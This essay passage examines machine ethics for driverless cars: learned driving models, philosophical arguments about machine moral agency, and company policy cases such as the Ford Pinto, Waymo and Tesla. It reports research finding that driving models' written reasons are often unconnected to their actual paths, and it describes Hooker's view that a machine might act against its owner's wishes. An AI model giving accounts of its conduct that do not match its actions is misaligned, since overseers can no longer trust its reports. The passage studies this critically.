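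The researchers then tested the model on about 3,600 new images against three parts of the UK Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. It passed 92.9 per cent of the checks. But on icy roads it kept to a safe speed only 43.6 per cent of the time, and it never slowed down when it had to give way to a pedestrian. Probably nobody chose this behaviour. Most likely, the teaching program did not slow for people waiting to cross, so the model had no example to copy.

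In a second stage of training, the model proposed four actions for each image. A simple formula for vehicle motion worked out where each action would take the car, and a logic program gave each applicable rule a score of +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if it did not:

reward = average rule score + small bonus for rules satisfied − (distance from the teacher's action)²

Training makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose only the give-way rule applies, the teacher kept the throttle at 0.6, and one proposed action eases it to 0.1, which slows the car. Slowing earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.05, minus 0.25 for departing from the teacher, for a total of 0.80. Copying the teacher earns −1, so the model learns to slow down. If the researchers had counted departures from the teacher ten times as heavily, slowing would have earned −1.45 and the model would have learned to drive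 on. That weight is part of an outcome policy, although a reader would not guess that it affects pedestrians.

The best version of Dagda and colleagues' model passed 97.6 per cent of the checks, gave way every time it should have, and always kept to a safe speed on ice. Following distance improved only slightly. When they retrained the model without the give-way rule, violations of that rule rose from zero to 6.1 per cent, and they concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. But leaving out the following-distance rule also raised give-way violations, to 4.4 per cent. Leaving out the speed rule raised them to 5.4 per cent, which an engineer who deleted that rule would probably not expect.

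The trained model never drove a car, even in the simulator, and the researchers scored its test with the same logic program that had supplied the reward. They also had to turn the Highway Code into numbers, because under the Code drivers are expected to suit their speed to the conditions and judge for themselves how slow that is.

### Reasons in words

Whether a car that writes down its reasons gives Marcus what he was asking for depends on where those reasons come from. The method in *XCoT-VLA* (2026) starts from a recorded drive. Software works out what the car did from nine seconds of motion, and a few vision-language models then suggest what in the scene would explain it. The explanation most consistent with the manoeuvre becomes training text. If the driver slowed down to look for a house number while a cyclist was ahead, the text may well give the cyclist as the reason.

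A model trained on such text can write plausible reasons that have little to do with where it steers. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which describes such reasoning as "ornamental", replaced models' written reasoning with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of its own recent motion.

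*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar result for Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip company Nvidia. The direction given in the models' text, left or right, gave almost no information about which side the path went to. A different model, AutoVLA, did much better, so the defect is not inherent in the method. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a model may state that it is yielding to a vulnerable road user while its path does the opposite.

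Instructions are not much more reliable. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) put simulated cars in the same situation twice with opposite instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight on, when both were safe. In 93.2 per cent of the runs in which a car followed its instruction, it did not also follow the opposite one. In most cases, then, the car may have done what it would have done anyway. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, one model, Alpamayo 1.5, had a perfect safety score but never followed both instructions in a pair. A company could therefore tell such a car in plain English to protect pedestrians first and have no assurance that the instruction made any difference.

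### Learning from human ratings

Engineers can also base the reward on people's judgements. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a small network to take over when braking cannot prevent a collision. The network chooses whether the car holds its course, swerves left or swerves right. They described each of 200 such situations with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. No car drove through these situations, even in simulation.

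Two people recruited from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. A second network learned to give each manoeuvre a score, r, that would predict their answers:

probability that the raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the raters should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The reward weighted these scores at 0.7 and fixed safety terms at 0.3.

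Mbrice and colleagues compared the results with two ethical theories. In their utilitarian version, the car should hit as few pedestrians as possible. In their Kantian version, it should always hold course, because swerving into somebody would use that person as a means. This is a doubtful reading of Kant, since it would require a car to drive into five people even when the next lane is empty. A network can also satisfy this rule without responding to the situation at all. The researchers used it only to check that the training worked.

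After training on the human ratings, the utilitarian version chose the right action in 42.5 per cent of the test cases. A version rewarded without the ratings peaked at 90.3 per cent during training. Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the situations, the network trained on the ratings chose self-sacrifice over saving the most people, because the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice. They conclude that it learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

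If so, the raters differed from most people in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, who approved of sacrificing a passenger to save many pedestrians but not to save one. With only two raters, nobody can tell whether a preference is widely shared or personal, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge.

Something else also seems to have gone wrong. The network never swerved left, which was the right action in half of the 200 situations, but it did swerve right. It is hard to think of a moral view that would explain this. A network that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent. The definition of the right action also counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that killed everyone in the car would be correct if it hit the fewest people outside. Self-sacrifice therefore does not easily explain the network's many wrong choices.

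The experiment better supports a more modest claim. The researchers specified one goal but let two raters determine most of the reward. The resulting network did not pursue that goal, and quite possibly did not pursue what the raters wanted either.

### Overtaking a cyclist

People may find it easier to give reasons for everyday manoeuvres than for crashes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in driverless cars for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They identified 13 kinds of reason from the answers that should influence a car's manoeuvres, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local custom.

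The specialists then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, which forbid overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and the passenger has an important meeting. Several specialists expected the car to stay behind, often because its makers program it to obey the law, and some because staying back is safer. Only one, who worked on the law of driverless cars, said that it *should* stay behind. At least six said that it should overtake. Some of them also gave safety as a reason, since following a cyclist closely for a long time stresses the cyclist and disrupts the traffic.

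In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons like these would change a model's decision. They used three versions of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They gave each version a still image of a similar scene from CARLA, with speeds and distances described in words, and asked whether the car should overtake. Without the reasons, every version stayed behind in all 30 runs. With the 13 reasons in the prompt, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it also had to reason step by step. The smallest version never overtook with the reasons alone, and did so in at most 11 of 30 runs with step-by-step reasoning.

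The added text clearly changed the model's answer, but it is less clear that the model weighed the reasons, and the researchers do not claim to have shown how it used them. Under the prompt, avoiding physical harm always came first, and legality, efficiency and the other considerations had to be weighed against one another, which comes close to permitting the car to cross the line. The researchers had also selected the prompt that best reproduced the experts' preference for overtaking.

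They then varied the situation with an oncoming car in view, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. Each row after the first changes one thing:

| Situation | Estimated chance of overtaking (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car 1.7 seconds away | 12.4 |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3 |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9 |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6 |
| Model told to keep its explanation short | 0.2 |

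The model responded sensibly to the distance of the oncoming car. But it was less likely to overtake when a passenger was in a hurry, which the researchers had not expected. The length of the explanation had the largest effect in the fitted model, although it is not a reason for or against overtaking.

Short explanations cut the model's overtaking rate from 93 per cent to zero when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away, but raised it from 77 to 97 per cent in an earlier test on an empty road, so they did not make the model more cautious in every situation. The model arguably drove better with short explanations. They were certainly more practical, because the long ones took 17 to 20 seconds, by which time any emergency would be over.

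In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar instability outside driving. They asked 23 vision-language models moral questions with pictures, then made changes that did not affect the moral facts. On average, the models reversed their verdicts 40.3 per cent of the time. One of the 23 was the small Qwen model that Dagda and colleagues used to build their driver. Further training on driving may change how such a model behaves, but a car's makers should not assume that its moral judgements will be consistent.

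### Tests and outside rules

A company that cannot find a rule inside the network still decides whether the network is good enough to release, and that decision depends heavily on what it tests. If a regulator had required 90 per cent compliance overall, Dagda and colleagues' first model would have passed, even though it never gave way to pedestrians. It would have failed a separate test for pedestrians. A retrained version may be better on average but worse in particular scenes, so someone has to decide whether, for example, fewer crashes on motorways are worth a few more at crossings.

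Engineers can also put written rules outside the network. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed constraints on vision-language-action models come mainly from separate rule-based programs, some of them called shields. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit, describes a related arrangement in Nvidia's design for production cars. A conventional planner and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an *arbitration layer* evaluates the two and picks one. The layer needs something like a cost function to score the paths, so someone must again decide how much a passenger's risk should count against a pedestrian's. However, the layer can only choose between the two proposed paths, one of which comes from a network with no written rule.

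### Who chose the outcome

Carr and his reader Mark disagreed about who would decide a car's rules, but both assumed there would be rules to write. That assumption may not hold for cars that learn to drive. Dagda and colleagues' first model ignored pedestrians, though as far as anyone can tell, nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

This is a difficulty for the simplest form of the embedded-choice objection, which requires that a person chose the outcome. Its defenders can reply that people chose the recordings, the reward, the raters and the pass mark, and that the car's behaviour followed from these. That is true, but a person can choose a cause without choosing all its effects, especially when they are as hard to foresee as the effect of a speed rule on giving way. Some harms may then fall into a responsibility gap. The objection is stronger once somebody has tested the car. Once Dagda and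 colleagues had seen that their model never gave way to pedestrians, releasing it unchanged would have been a decision about pedestrians, whoever or whatever had produced the behaviour.

People who want cars to have ethics of their own don't gain much from learned driving either. A network that gives way because its training rewarded giving way is closer to Moor's implicit ethical agent, like the cockpit alarm, than to his explicit one. Writing a reason for its driving doesn't make it explicit if engineers can replace that reason with its opposite and the car still takes the same path. A model whose path did depend on its stated reasons would be a better candidate for an explicit agent, and AutoVLA's results suggest that engineers may be able to build one.

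## Whether a car that follows ethical rules makes a moral decision

Moor would call a car an explicit agent if it applied ethical principles to the traffic around it and steered accordingly. Such a car might give a wobbling cyclist as much room as a considerate driver would. Several philosophers would still deny that the car had made a moral decision, because they think a moral decision takes more than applying the right rule.

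### Müller's argument

Vincent Müller, a philosopher of technology, gave a compact version of this view in AI4Europe's *Ethics for Machines?* (2021). He thinks that machine ethics rests on a confusion about what machines are. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only someone who can be responsible for their actions can have moral obligations.
2. To be responsible for an action, a person must know what they are doing and be able to do otherwise.
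3. A machine that follows a rule does not know what it is doing and cannot do otherwise.
4. Therefore, a machine that follows a rule has no moral obligations.
5. Ethics is about obligations, so the ethics of driverless cars applies to the people who make and use them, and not to the cars.

Müller supports the second premise with small children and dogs, whom we do not hold fully responsible because they don't fully know what they are doing. For the third, he writes out a rule:

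if H = 1 and M = 0, then set B = 1

Let H mean that there is a human on the road, M that the human is moving, and B that the car brakes. The rule makes the car brake for someone who is standing still, which sounds like a duty when put into words. But a toaster can follow the same rule, and nobody thinks it has a duty to avoid burning the toast. For the toaster, H means that somebody has pressed the button, M that the heat sensor is over its maximum, and B that the heating coils are on.

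People fall into what Müller calls a "behaviourist trap" when they infer that a machine is like them because it behaves like them. That kind of inference is fair when a woman screams after a brick falls on her foot, but when people apply it to a machine, they ignore what is going on inside.

Müller still thinks we can judge machines. He says that a good machine is one that contributes to human happiness, just as Aristotle thought that a good knife is one that does well what knives are for. If a car doesn't contribute to human happiness, its makers are responsible.

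### How much the toaster proves

A car's planner is far more complicated than a toaster, but that does little to show that the car makes moral decisions, because anybody can relabel a complicated formula too. A warehouse robot could use the Munich planner's calculation of total risk with crates in place of people and breakages in place of injuries, and the arithmetic would be the same.

A more promising argument is that the labels in a car are not arbitrary. H equals 1 because a camera has picked out a person, and the Munich planner's harm scores come from records of people who were hurt. But Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, deny that a machine understands what its numbers stand for. They argue that an image labelled "cat" gives a computer no knowledge of real cats, because programmers and users supply the meaning. They think dignity and justice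 are even harder for a machine to understand, because people deliberate about these values using history, a lifetime of education and some idea of a good life, none of which is in the data.

The toaster example shows that following a rule is not enough for a moral decision, but not that no machine could ever make one. A rule much like Müller's roughly describes when a nerve cell fires, yet people, whose brains are made of such cells, have obligations. Müller says to look at the internal mechanism but not which mechanism would be enough. This omission matters little for present cars, since nobody has given a good reason to think that a planner that adds up risks knows what an injury is.

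### Whether a machine could do otherwise

The other half of the third premise concerns freedom. In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson tests computers against the five conditions in the usual philosophical account of action: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; something outward happens, such as a movement of the agent's body; the agent's internal states cause this event; the event has an effect on the world; and the effect is on somebody who can benefit or suffer from it. A car that brakes for a pedestrian arguably meets the last four. Johnson says it fails the first because computers have no mental states and, even if we called their internal states mental, these would not include an intention that arises from freedom.

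Johnson illustrates this freedom with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and have a gun at hand, but only John shoots. Johnson says the difference is John's intention, which he freely formed. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

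Cognitive scientists and computer ethicists can reply that neural networks are unpredictable too. Johnson answers that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. That is a good reason for doubt, but not enough to support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. She is right that unpredictability alone isn't enough. If engineers added a random number to the planner's scores, the car could act differently in the same situation, but nobody would think it more blameworthy.

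Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, objects to the requirement because human behaviour also has physical causes. If having such causes rules out agency, people aren't agents either. Müller therefore needs a sense of "could have done otherwise" that applies to people but not to planners. A common suggestion is that a person could have done otherwise if they would have acted differently given a good reason to. A planner meets that standard fairly well, since it would have picked another path if the cyclist had been closer. The argument from freedom is therefore weaker than the argument from understanding, and Müller's third premise has to rely mostly on understanding.

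### Hooker's autonomous machines

In Hooker's account of agency, an action is behaviour that we can explain both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons for it. We can explain a mosquito's bite or a hiccup only by its physical causes, but when someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups, we can also explain this by their reason for doing it.

A machine could meet this standard even if its owner knew its entire program. Hooker imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When asked why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely make sense of the robot's behaviour in this way, the owner may regard it as an agent, even if it has no feelings.

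Present driving software mostly fails this test. Alpamayo's written reasons gave almost no information about which way it would steer, so they do not explain its behaviour. A planner with a readable cost function is a harder case. Its scores explain why the car chose one path over another, but it is doubtful that a lower score is the planner's own reason, rather than a number that engineers can treat as a reason. Müller would say that the planner has no more reasons of its own than a toaster does.

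Hooker then derives obligations from agency. Reasons apply to everyone in the same position, so an agent's reasons must still make sense if everybody who has them acts on them. Driving along the hard shoulder to get past a traffic jam fails this test, because if every driver who wanted to get past did it, the shoulder would be jammed too. Somebody who does it anyway has incoherent reasons, which on Hooker's view cannot explain behaviour as an action. On this view, all genuine actions are therefore ethical, and so is a truly autonomous machine.

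That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of it follows from the definition of "action". If a car swerved into a cyclist for a bad reason, Hooker would have to say that it had not acted autonomously, but this definition would not protect the cyclist. He also suggests that engineers train a network to produce reasons for its output and then test those reasons for coherence, but we can't assume this would work.

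The more important disagreement with Müller is over the first premise. The machines Hooker describes would have obligations, even though neither they nor anyone else is responsible in Johnson's deep sense. Hooker thinks we should ask which incentives lead to good conduct instead of whether the machine or its designer is responsible. One possible incentive is to make manufacturers pay for defects even if they were careful.

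Separating obligation from blame is reasonable up to a point, since we can say that a small child should not have hit someone, yet not hold the child fully responsible. But Hooker's view has serious consequences. We would owe autonomous machines the respect we owe other agents, and throwing out an obsolete household robot would be murder. He does not say that we should build such machines, and a carmaker who accepted his argument would have a strong reason not to build them.

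### The Andersons' reply

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, whose 2007 paper helped to found machine ethics, defend the field but claim much less for machines. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), eight writers separately answer the same critics. The Andersons say there that an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them, but not in the way that people are thought to. It lacks the qualities that make people morally responsible, so it is not a full ethical agent. They count this as an advantage, because they don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its bad behaviour.

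We can accept everything Müller says about responsibility without giving up machine ethics, because a machine can take ethical considerations into account without having any obligations. Tax software calculates what somebody owes without owing anything itself. Similarly, a car could work out which path a conscientious person would choose, and take it, without having a duty to do so.

The gap in Müller's argument is therefore between the fourth and fifth steps. Müller has shown that the makers have all the obligations, but not what they should build to meet them. One way may be to build a car that compares people's risks and applies a principle to those risks.

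The Andersons also think ethical behaviour involves more than avoiding harm. Their example is a robot looking after a young child who is about to run in front of a speeding car. The robot should push the child over, even though this will hurt the child a little. It doesn't need feelings to do this, and they would rather it had none, because emotion often leads people to behave badly. But it must recognise and respond to the feelings of the people around it.

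### Whether the car breaks the chain of responsibility

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne (2020) starts from the premise that cars are not moral agents. According to Rigley's 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Etienne argues that the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when cars make ethical decisions automatically, and he would leave those decisions to human drivers.

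Johnson's account of simpler machines suggests that what a machine does can still be connected to the people behind it, even though the machine is not an agent. She describes a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child many years later. Neither the soldiers nor the designer meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson says the same of software that learns. If its designers and users cannot foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk when they create and release it.

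This is also what Johnson means when she calls computers "moral entities". People made them to behave in certain ways, so they differ from natural objects, even though they are not agents. Woollard mentioned the view that a driverless car is no more a moral agent than lightning. Johnson would agree, but add that the car, unlike lightning, has a designer, and that the car itself is a proper subject of moral evaluation, along with its designer and user.

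Etienne's premise that cars are not agents is therefore not enough. He would also have to show that the people behind the car had too little control over its behaviour, or knew too little about it, to be responsible. His remedy of returning the decision to the driver is also impossible in a Level 4 car, which has no driver, so he is in effect arguing against having such cars. Rigley finds that part of the paper less convincing, and points out that the difficulty of putting human ethics into code doesn't mean that machines will never be involved in ethical decisions.

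### Safe cars or moral cars

The critics whom the Andersons were answering thought the whole project was unnecessary. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. One of their examples is a therapy dog in a care home, which nobody expects to reason about ethics. Another is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the software, but the human operator still decides what to do.

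Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine doesn't need moral reasoning to avoid causing harm. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody suggests that they need it. If machine ethicists only want to prevent injuries, then "safe" is the right word for their machines. Calling them "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. If a machine is too complex for its designers to predict, they can restrict where people use it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

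Their examples fit driverless cars badly. Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti leaves the important part of the task to a person. A driverless car takes over the whole task, including the parts that call for moral judgement when a person drives. Fossa sees three options: society can forbid such cars, build them without regard for the moral side of driving, or build them to take account of it, which he prefers. Restricting where the cars operate does not remove the problem. Level 4 cars already work only under set conditions, but a district with good maps and dry weather still has children and cyclists.

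The comparison with lawnmowers also fails because a guard on a lawnmower makes it safer for everyone nearby, whereas a car that moves away from a cyclist may move towards oncoming traffic. In the worked example with the pedestrian, the cyclist and the barrier, braking in lane was safest for the passenger and steering into the barrier was safest for the pedestrian, so an engineer instructed to build a safe car would still have to choose between them.

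Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, have a different reason for thinking that cars need no ethics. They doubt that machines can become moral agents, since an agent must be aware of itself, understand moral principles and have a motive to follow them. They also doubt that a car could learn ethics by observing how people drive, because it would learn what is common rather than what is right. But they mainly argue that society does not leave most moral questions about driving to individual drivers. The law already forbids speeding and drunk driving, so a car only needs to obey it. For the choices that remain, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers its owner's values from past behaviour and passes them on to the car. If the owner buys recycled paper, for example, the bot might set the car to switch off its engine at stops. In the rare crashes that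 neither law nor preference covers, the Etzionis would let chance determine who is harmed.

They are right that people exaggerate how many moral questions are open. But the law does not specify how much risk a car may impose on one person to spare another, and even where the law is clear, its answer is sometimes doubtful. Several of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed, for example, thought that a car should cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist. Choosing a path at random is also a policy for distributing risk, and not obviously a good one if one path would slightly injure somebody and the other would kill somebody.

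### Ethical behaviour without ethical reasoning

Evans and colleagues accept nearly all of the case against artificial moral agents and still think that engineers must build something like ethics into a car. They imagine a coffee machine that takes no orders and whose program determines which of the people in front of it get a cup. Somebody notices that it serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but to us its behaviour is discrimination. Any machine that acts without a command may do things that matter morally to people, even though they mean nothing to the machine, so its designers have to limit what it can do.

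In ordinary driving, a car can usually keep everybody safe. When it cannot, Evans and colleagues treat each person nearby as having a claim to safety. The strength of the claim depends on how badly a collision would hurt that person and on a weight called a *valence*, which reflects what the public thinks that person is owed. They use a *profile* to settle conflicts between claims. Under one profile, the car favours the person with the highest valence unless this would put its passenger at risk of death or severe injury.

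The researchers describe how this would change an existing planner. The earlier version set one penalty for a collision and another for passing close to someone, regardless of who the person was. The new version multiplies both penalties by a weight, so the car may slow down for a cyclist with a strong claim when it would otherwise have kept its speed.

If every available action leads to a collision, the planner drops progress and comfort from its calculation and estimates the expected harm to each person, using much the same quantities as the Munich planner. One profile, which draws on Rawls, keeps the car within the traffic code and away from people who had no part in creating the danger, so the car may never use the pavement. Among the remaining actions, the planner minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that nobody else's expected harm rises above a set limit.

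A car could evidently do all this without understanding Rawls. But the title *Automated Driving Without Ethics* is misleading, because people make many ethical choices when they set the valences and pick a profile. Some of these choices are questionable. Evans and colleagues mention age groups and genders among the categories that might affect a valence. They insist that valences don't measure how popular somebody is, but if valences follow public expectations, engineers will need a way to keep prejudice out of them.

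Geisslinger and colleagues, who call their planner ethical, use a similar design, which also puts ethical weights into a cost function and borrows a rule from Rawls about the worst off. One team says its car makes ethical decisions and the other denies it, but an engineer could not tell from the formulas which team had made which claim.

### What depends on the word "decision"

Some of this dispute is therefore about what "decision" means. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, writes that "the vehicle (or the programmer in advance) must decide" how much risk to accept, as if the two were interchangeable, but they do different things. A programmer may spend weeks choosing a weight, can give reasons for it, and has a reputation at stake. The car's software compares paths in a fraction of a second and takes the one with the lowest score. Engineers also call this a decision,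 and Roff uses the word in that sense when describing cars that make sequential decisions under uncertainty. Driverless cars make moral decisions in the sense that they select among options that differ in whom they endanger, but not if a decision has to be made by someone who understands it and can answer for it.

Ben Byford, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, concludes that the argument is only about semantics, because the car's behaviour may be the same either way. This is true of a single manoeuvre, but the choice of words can affect what people do afterwards. An AIhub article warns that when people explain a failure by a system's "autonomous nature", they draw attention away from the human decisions in its training and deployment. Müller's stricter sense of "decision" is therefore useful, even though it doesn't settle how to build a car.

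Other parts of the dispute affect the design. If a car has no conscience, nobody can rely on one to guide it in situations its designers did not foresee. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) grants that a machine's motive to behave ethically comes from other actors, and infers that they must be able to verify its behaviour. This favours cost functions that an inspector can read, and tests that show whether changing a weight changes the car's path. Persuasive explanations from the car would not be enough. Neil Lawrence, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Accountability* (2025), says we "have not built machines that understand or suffer the consequences" of their errors. Blaming a car after a crash will therefore not make it drive more carefully.

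The two sides also disagree about how much freedom to give the machine. Hooker would want it to act on whatever reasons pass his tests, even against its owner's wishes. Adam Poulsen, writing for himself in the joint reply, would allow a machine to make ethical decisions only in situations its designers have chosen beforehand, and never at the expense of its safety features. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls and go faster, because independence matters to people. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again.

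## The objection that company policy has already made the moral decision

Poulsen's wheelchair takes the controls back from its user because its designers decided beforehand that it should. The embedded-choice objection extends this thought to everything a driverless car does. Mark, Chet and Finkelstein each stated part of it under Carr's blog post, and the parts fit together as follows:

1. How a driverless car treats the people around it follows from an outcome policy.
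2. People in companies set that policy, under commercial and legal pressure.
3. Setting the policy is the moral decision.
4. Therefore, by the time the car meets a cyclist or a pedestrian, there is no moral decision left for the machine to make.

Unlike Müller's argument, which depended on what machines can't understand, this objection would apply even to a machine that fully understood injuries, as long as it only carried out its maker's policy. It is also easier to check, because its second premise is about how companies behave.

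### Airbags and the Ford Pinto

Finkelstein wrote under *Moral code* that an airbag's settings are easy to program, and that "What the parameters should be is the moral choice." He chose airbags because nobody thinks they need a conscience. An airbag's controller measures how sharply the car is slowing and fires the bag when the reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the bag will go off in minor bumps and may do more damage than the bump. If it is too high, the bag will stay folded in some serious crashes. A bag that inflates hard enough to stop a large man without a seat belt can kill a child sitting close to it.

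American regulators made a choice of this kind about airbags in the 1990s. Their crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and airbags strong enough to pass it killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived. In 1997 the regulators allowed carmakers to fit weaker airbags, a decision that moved some risk from children to large adults who don't wear seat belts.

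The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, is a harsher precedent. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could rupture it and start a fire. According to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, Ford moved the tank to the rear to enlarge the luggage compartment. The company began making the factory equipment soon after design work started, and once it had invested $200 million in it, poor crash tests did not delay the car. *1978*, an account of the recall, describes two tests in which barriers moving at 21 miles per hour hit the car from behind and made it leak fuel. The engineers responsible for the parts still signed their approval, and the test results went to a meeting chaired by two vice-presidents. Harold Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that the highest level of management decided to produce the car.

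The philosopher Richard De George asked in 1981 what the engineers should have done. He thought that engineers in large companies do not usually set policy or decide which risks are acceptable. According to the summary of his view in *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017), engineers must meet the safety standards of their time but generally need not challenge their managers' decisions, and regulators have the main duty to correct such problems.

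De George did allow exceptions, which Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers may go public if the product threatens serious harm and they have reported the danger to their superiors and then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm, which few engineers could have in advance.

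This analysis supports the objection's second premise, but it limits "people in companies" to managers, which is probably too narrow for driverless cars. Borenstein and colleagues distinguish designers, who have a say in the higher-level decisions, from coders, who mostly implement what designers specify, though they admit that the line is not always sharp. Geisslinger did not need a vice-president's approval to decide to treat both sides of a car alike, so that front-seat passengers would not count for less. That decision looks like a detail of a formula, but it is also a decision about whose injuries matter.

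### Ford's calculation

The Pinto is famous mainly for a page of arithmetic. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced it from an internal Ford memorandum, which compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles that would be avoided:

benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

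cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

On these figures, the safer design was not worth its price. But if Ford's analysts had valued a death at anything above about $690,000 and left the other figures unchanged, the benefit would have exceeded the cost. Somebody's choice of one number therefore determined the answer, as with the invented weight of 1.15 on a passenger's risk.

The popular story misuses this page, however. Iseda points out in *How should we teach the Ford Pinto case?* that the memorandum had no direct connection with the Pinto's design. Its heading refers to leaks in a rollover test, not rear-end collisions, and its figure of 12.5 million vehicles is about nine times the number later recalled. The car's record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) relies on the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, who cited 7.0 fatal accidents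 with fire per million Pintos, against 7.3 for all small cars. But for fatal fires after rear-end collisions alone, another Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate about 22 per cent above its competitors'.

These corrections matter for judging how badly Ford behaved, but they matter less to the embedded-choice objection, which depends only on the fact that people at Ford decided where the tank went and sold the car after seeing the tests.

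Schwartz also noted that California's highest court encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits, in an opinion issued two weeks before the best-known Pinto lawsuit went to the jury. But he thought many companies hesitated to do so, because jurors still find such weighing unconscionable. This gives carmakers a reason to make the trade-off without writing it down. They would find that difficult with a planner like the one from Munich, because its cost function is a written trade-off between people's safety and the speed and comfort of the journey.

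### What carmakers do now

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco used to let other drivers go first at stop signs and wait behind double-parked cars. In 2025 they began to change lanes briskly and take their turn. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a man on a crossing who was surprised when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

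This is very direct evidence for the second premise, because a manager described the policy and gave a commercial reason for it. Ludwick also gave a reason based on the public interest, that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He added that road rules can conflict. A car should not cross a double yellow line, but it should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Waymo settled this case with a software update, although the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed had disagreed about a very similar one, with a cyclist in place of the truck.

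Tesla lets the customer take part in the choice. Despite its name, its Full Self-Driving system is driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid tested an update with five driving profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Mad Max was new and the fastest. Of the four profiles he tried, only Sloth kept to the speed limit. On Standard, the car passed a school at 30 miles per hour, although its screen showed a limit of 20. Magid had checked that no children were nearby. The update also removed the maximum speed setting. A Tesla engineer, Phil Duan, wrote that this setting was "still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether".

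In October 2025 the American road safety regulator asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max profile. The regulator added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws, David Shepardson reported for Reuters. That describes the driver's legal duty, but it doesn't explain why the car was doing 30 past the school. Magid had chosen the Standard profile, but people at Tesla had decided how a car on that profile would drive. A driver may be responsible for supervising a policy that somebody else wrote, and in this case could no longer adjust it except by picking another profile or switching the system off.

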